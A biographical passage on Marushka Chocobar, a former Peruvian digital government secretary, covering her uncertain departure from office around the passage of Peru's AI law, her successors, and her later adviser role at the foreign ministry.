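As Secretary, Chocobar also spoke abroad. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists her on its speaker page *Marushka Chocobar* as a guest at an event on technology in Latin America's response to the pandemic. The Secretariat sought European Union help to get Peruvians' digital identity credentials recognized in other countries. In December 2022 she announced that Peru would chair the inter-American network for digital government in 2023. Whether she held the chair herself depends on when she left office.

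She left her post between December 2022 and October 2023, but it is unknown whether she resigned or the government replaced her. Two new prime ministers took office in December 2022, after Castillo's removal, and either could have replaced her. Her slides from October 2023 list no government post, and one covers the newly approved policy she had promoted in office.

Congress's AI law, Law 31814, dates from July 2023, inside that gap, so it is unclear whether she was still Secretary when it passed. The question matters because the law made the PCM, through the Secretariat, the national authority on AI. The resolution appointing her successor would settle the question. No known document shows that she worked on the law's regulation, which the government approved in September 2025.

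Vilchez Inga, her former deputy for technology, later became Secretary. An undated profile from España-Perú gives his title but not the date he took over, so someone else may have served between Chocobar and him. Giannina Gamio took over the digital policy branch in May 2024, according to a list of officials from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros (2025). Ernesto Carrera Salas became acting Secretary on 28 February 2026, as the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros recorded the following month.

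Chocobar returned to government on 1 February 2024 as an adviser in the foreign minister's office, another post of trust. The Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores' *Resolución Ministerial N° 0789-2024-RE* (2024) accepts her "irrevocable" resignation, effective 1 November 2024, and thanks her for her services, but gives no reason and does not describe her work. The ministry received her resignation letter on 11 October, about five weeks after Elmer Schialer had replaced the minister under whom she joined. Advisers often leave when a minister changes, so this may be the only reason she resigned.

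She is not known to have held a public post since then, including under the government that took office in July 2026. An appointment would normally appear in the official gazette.
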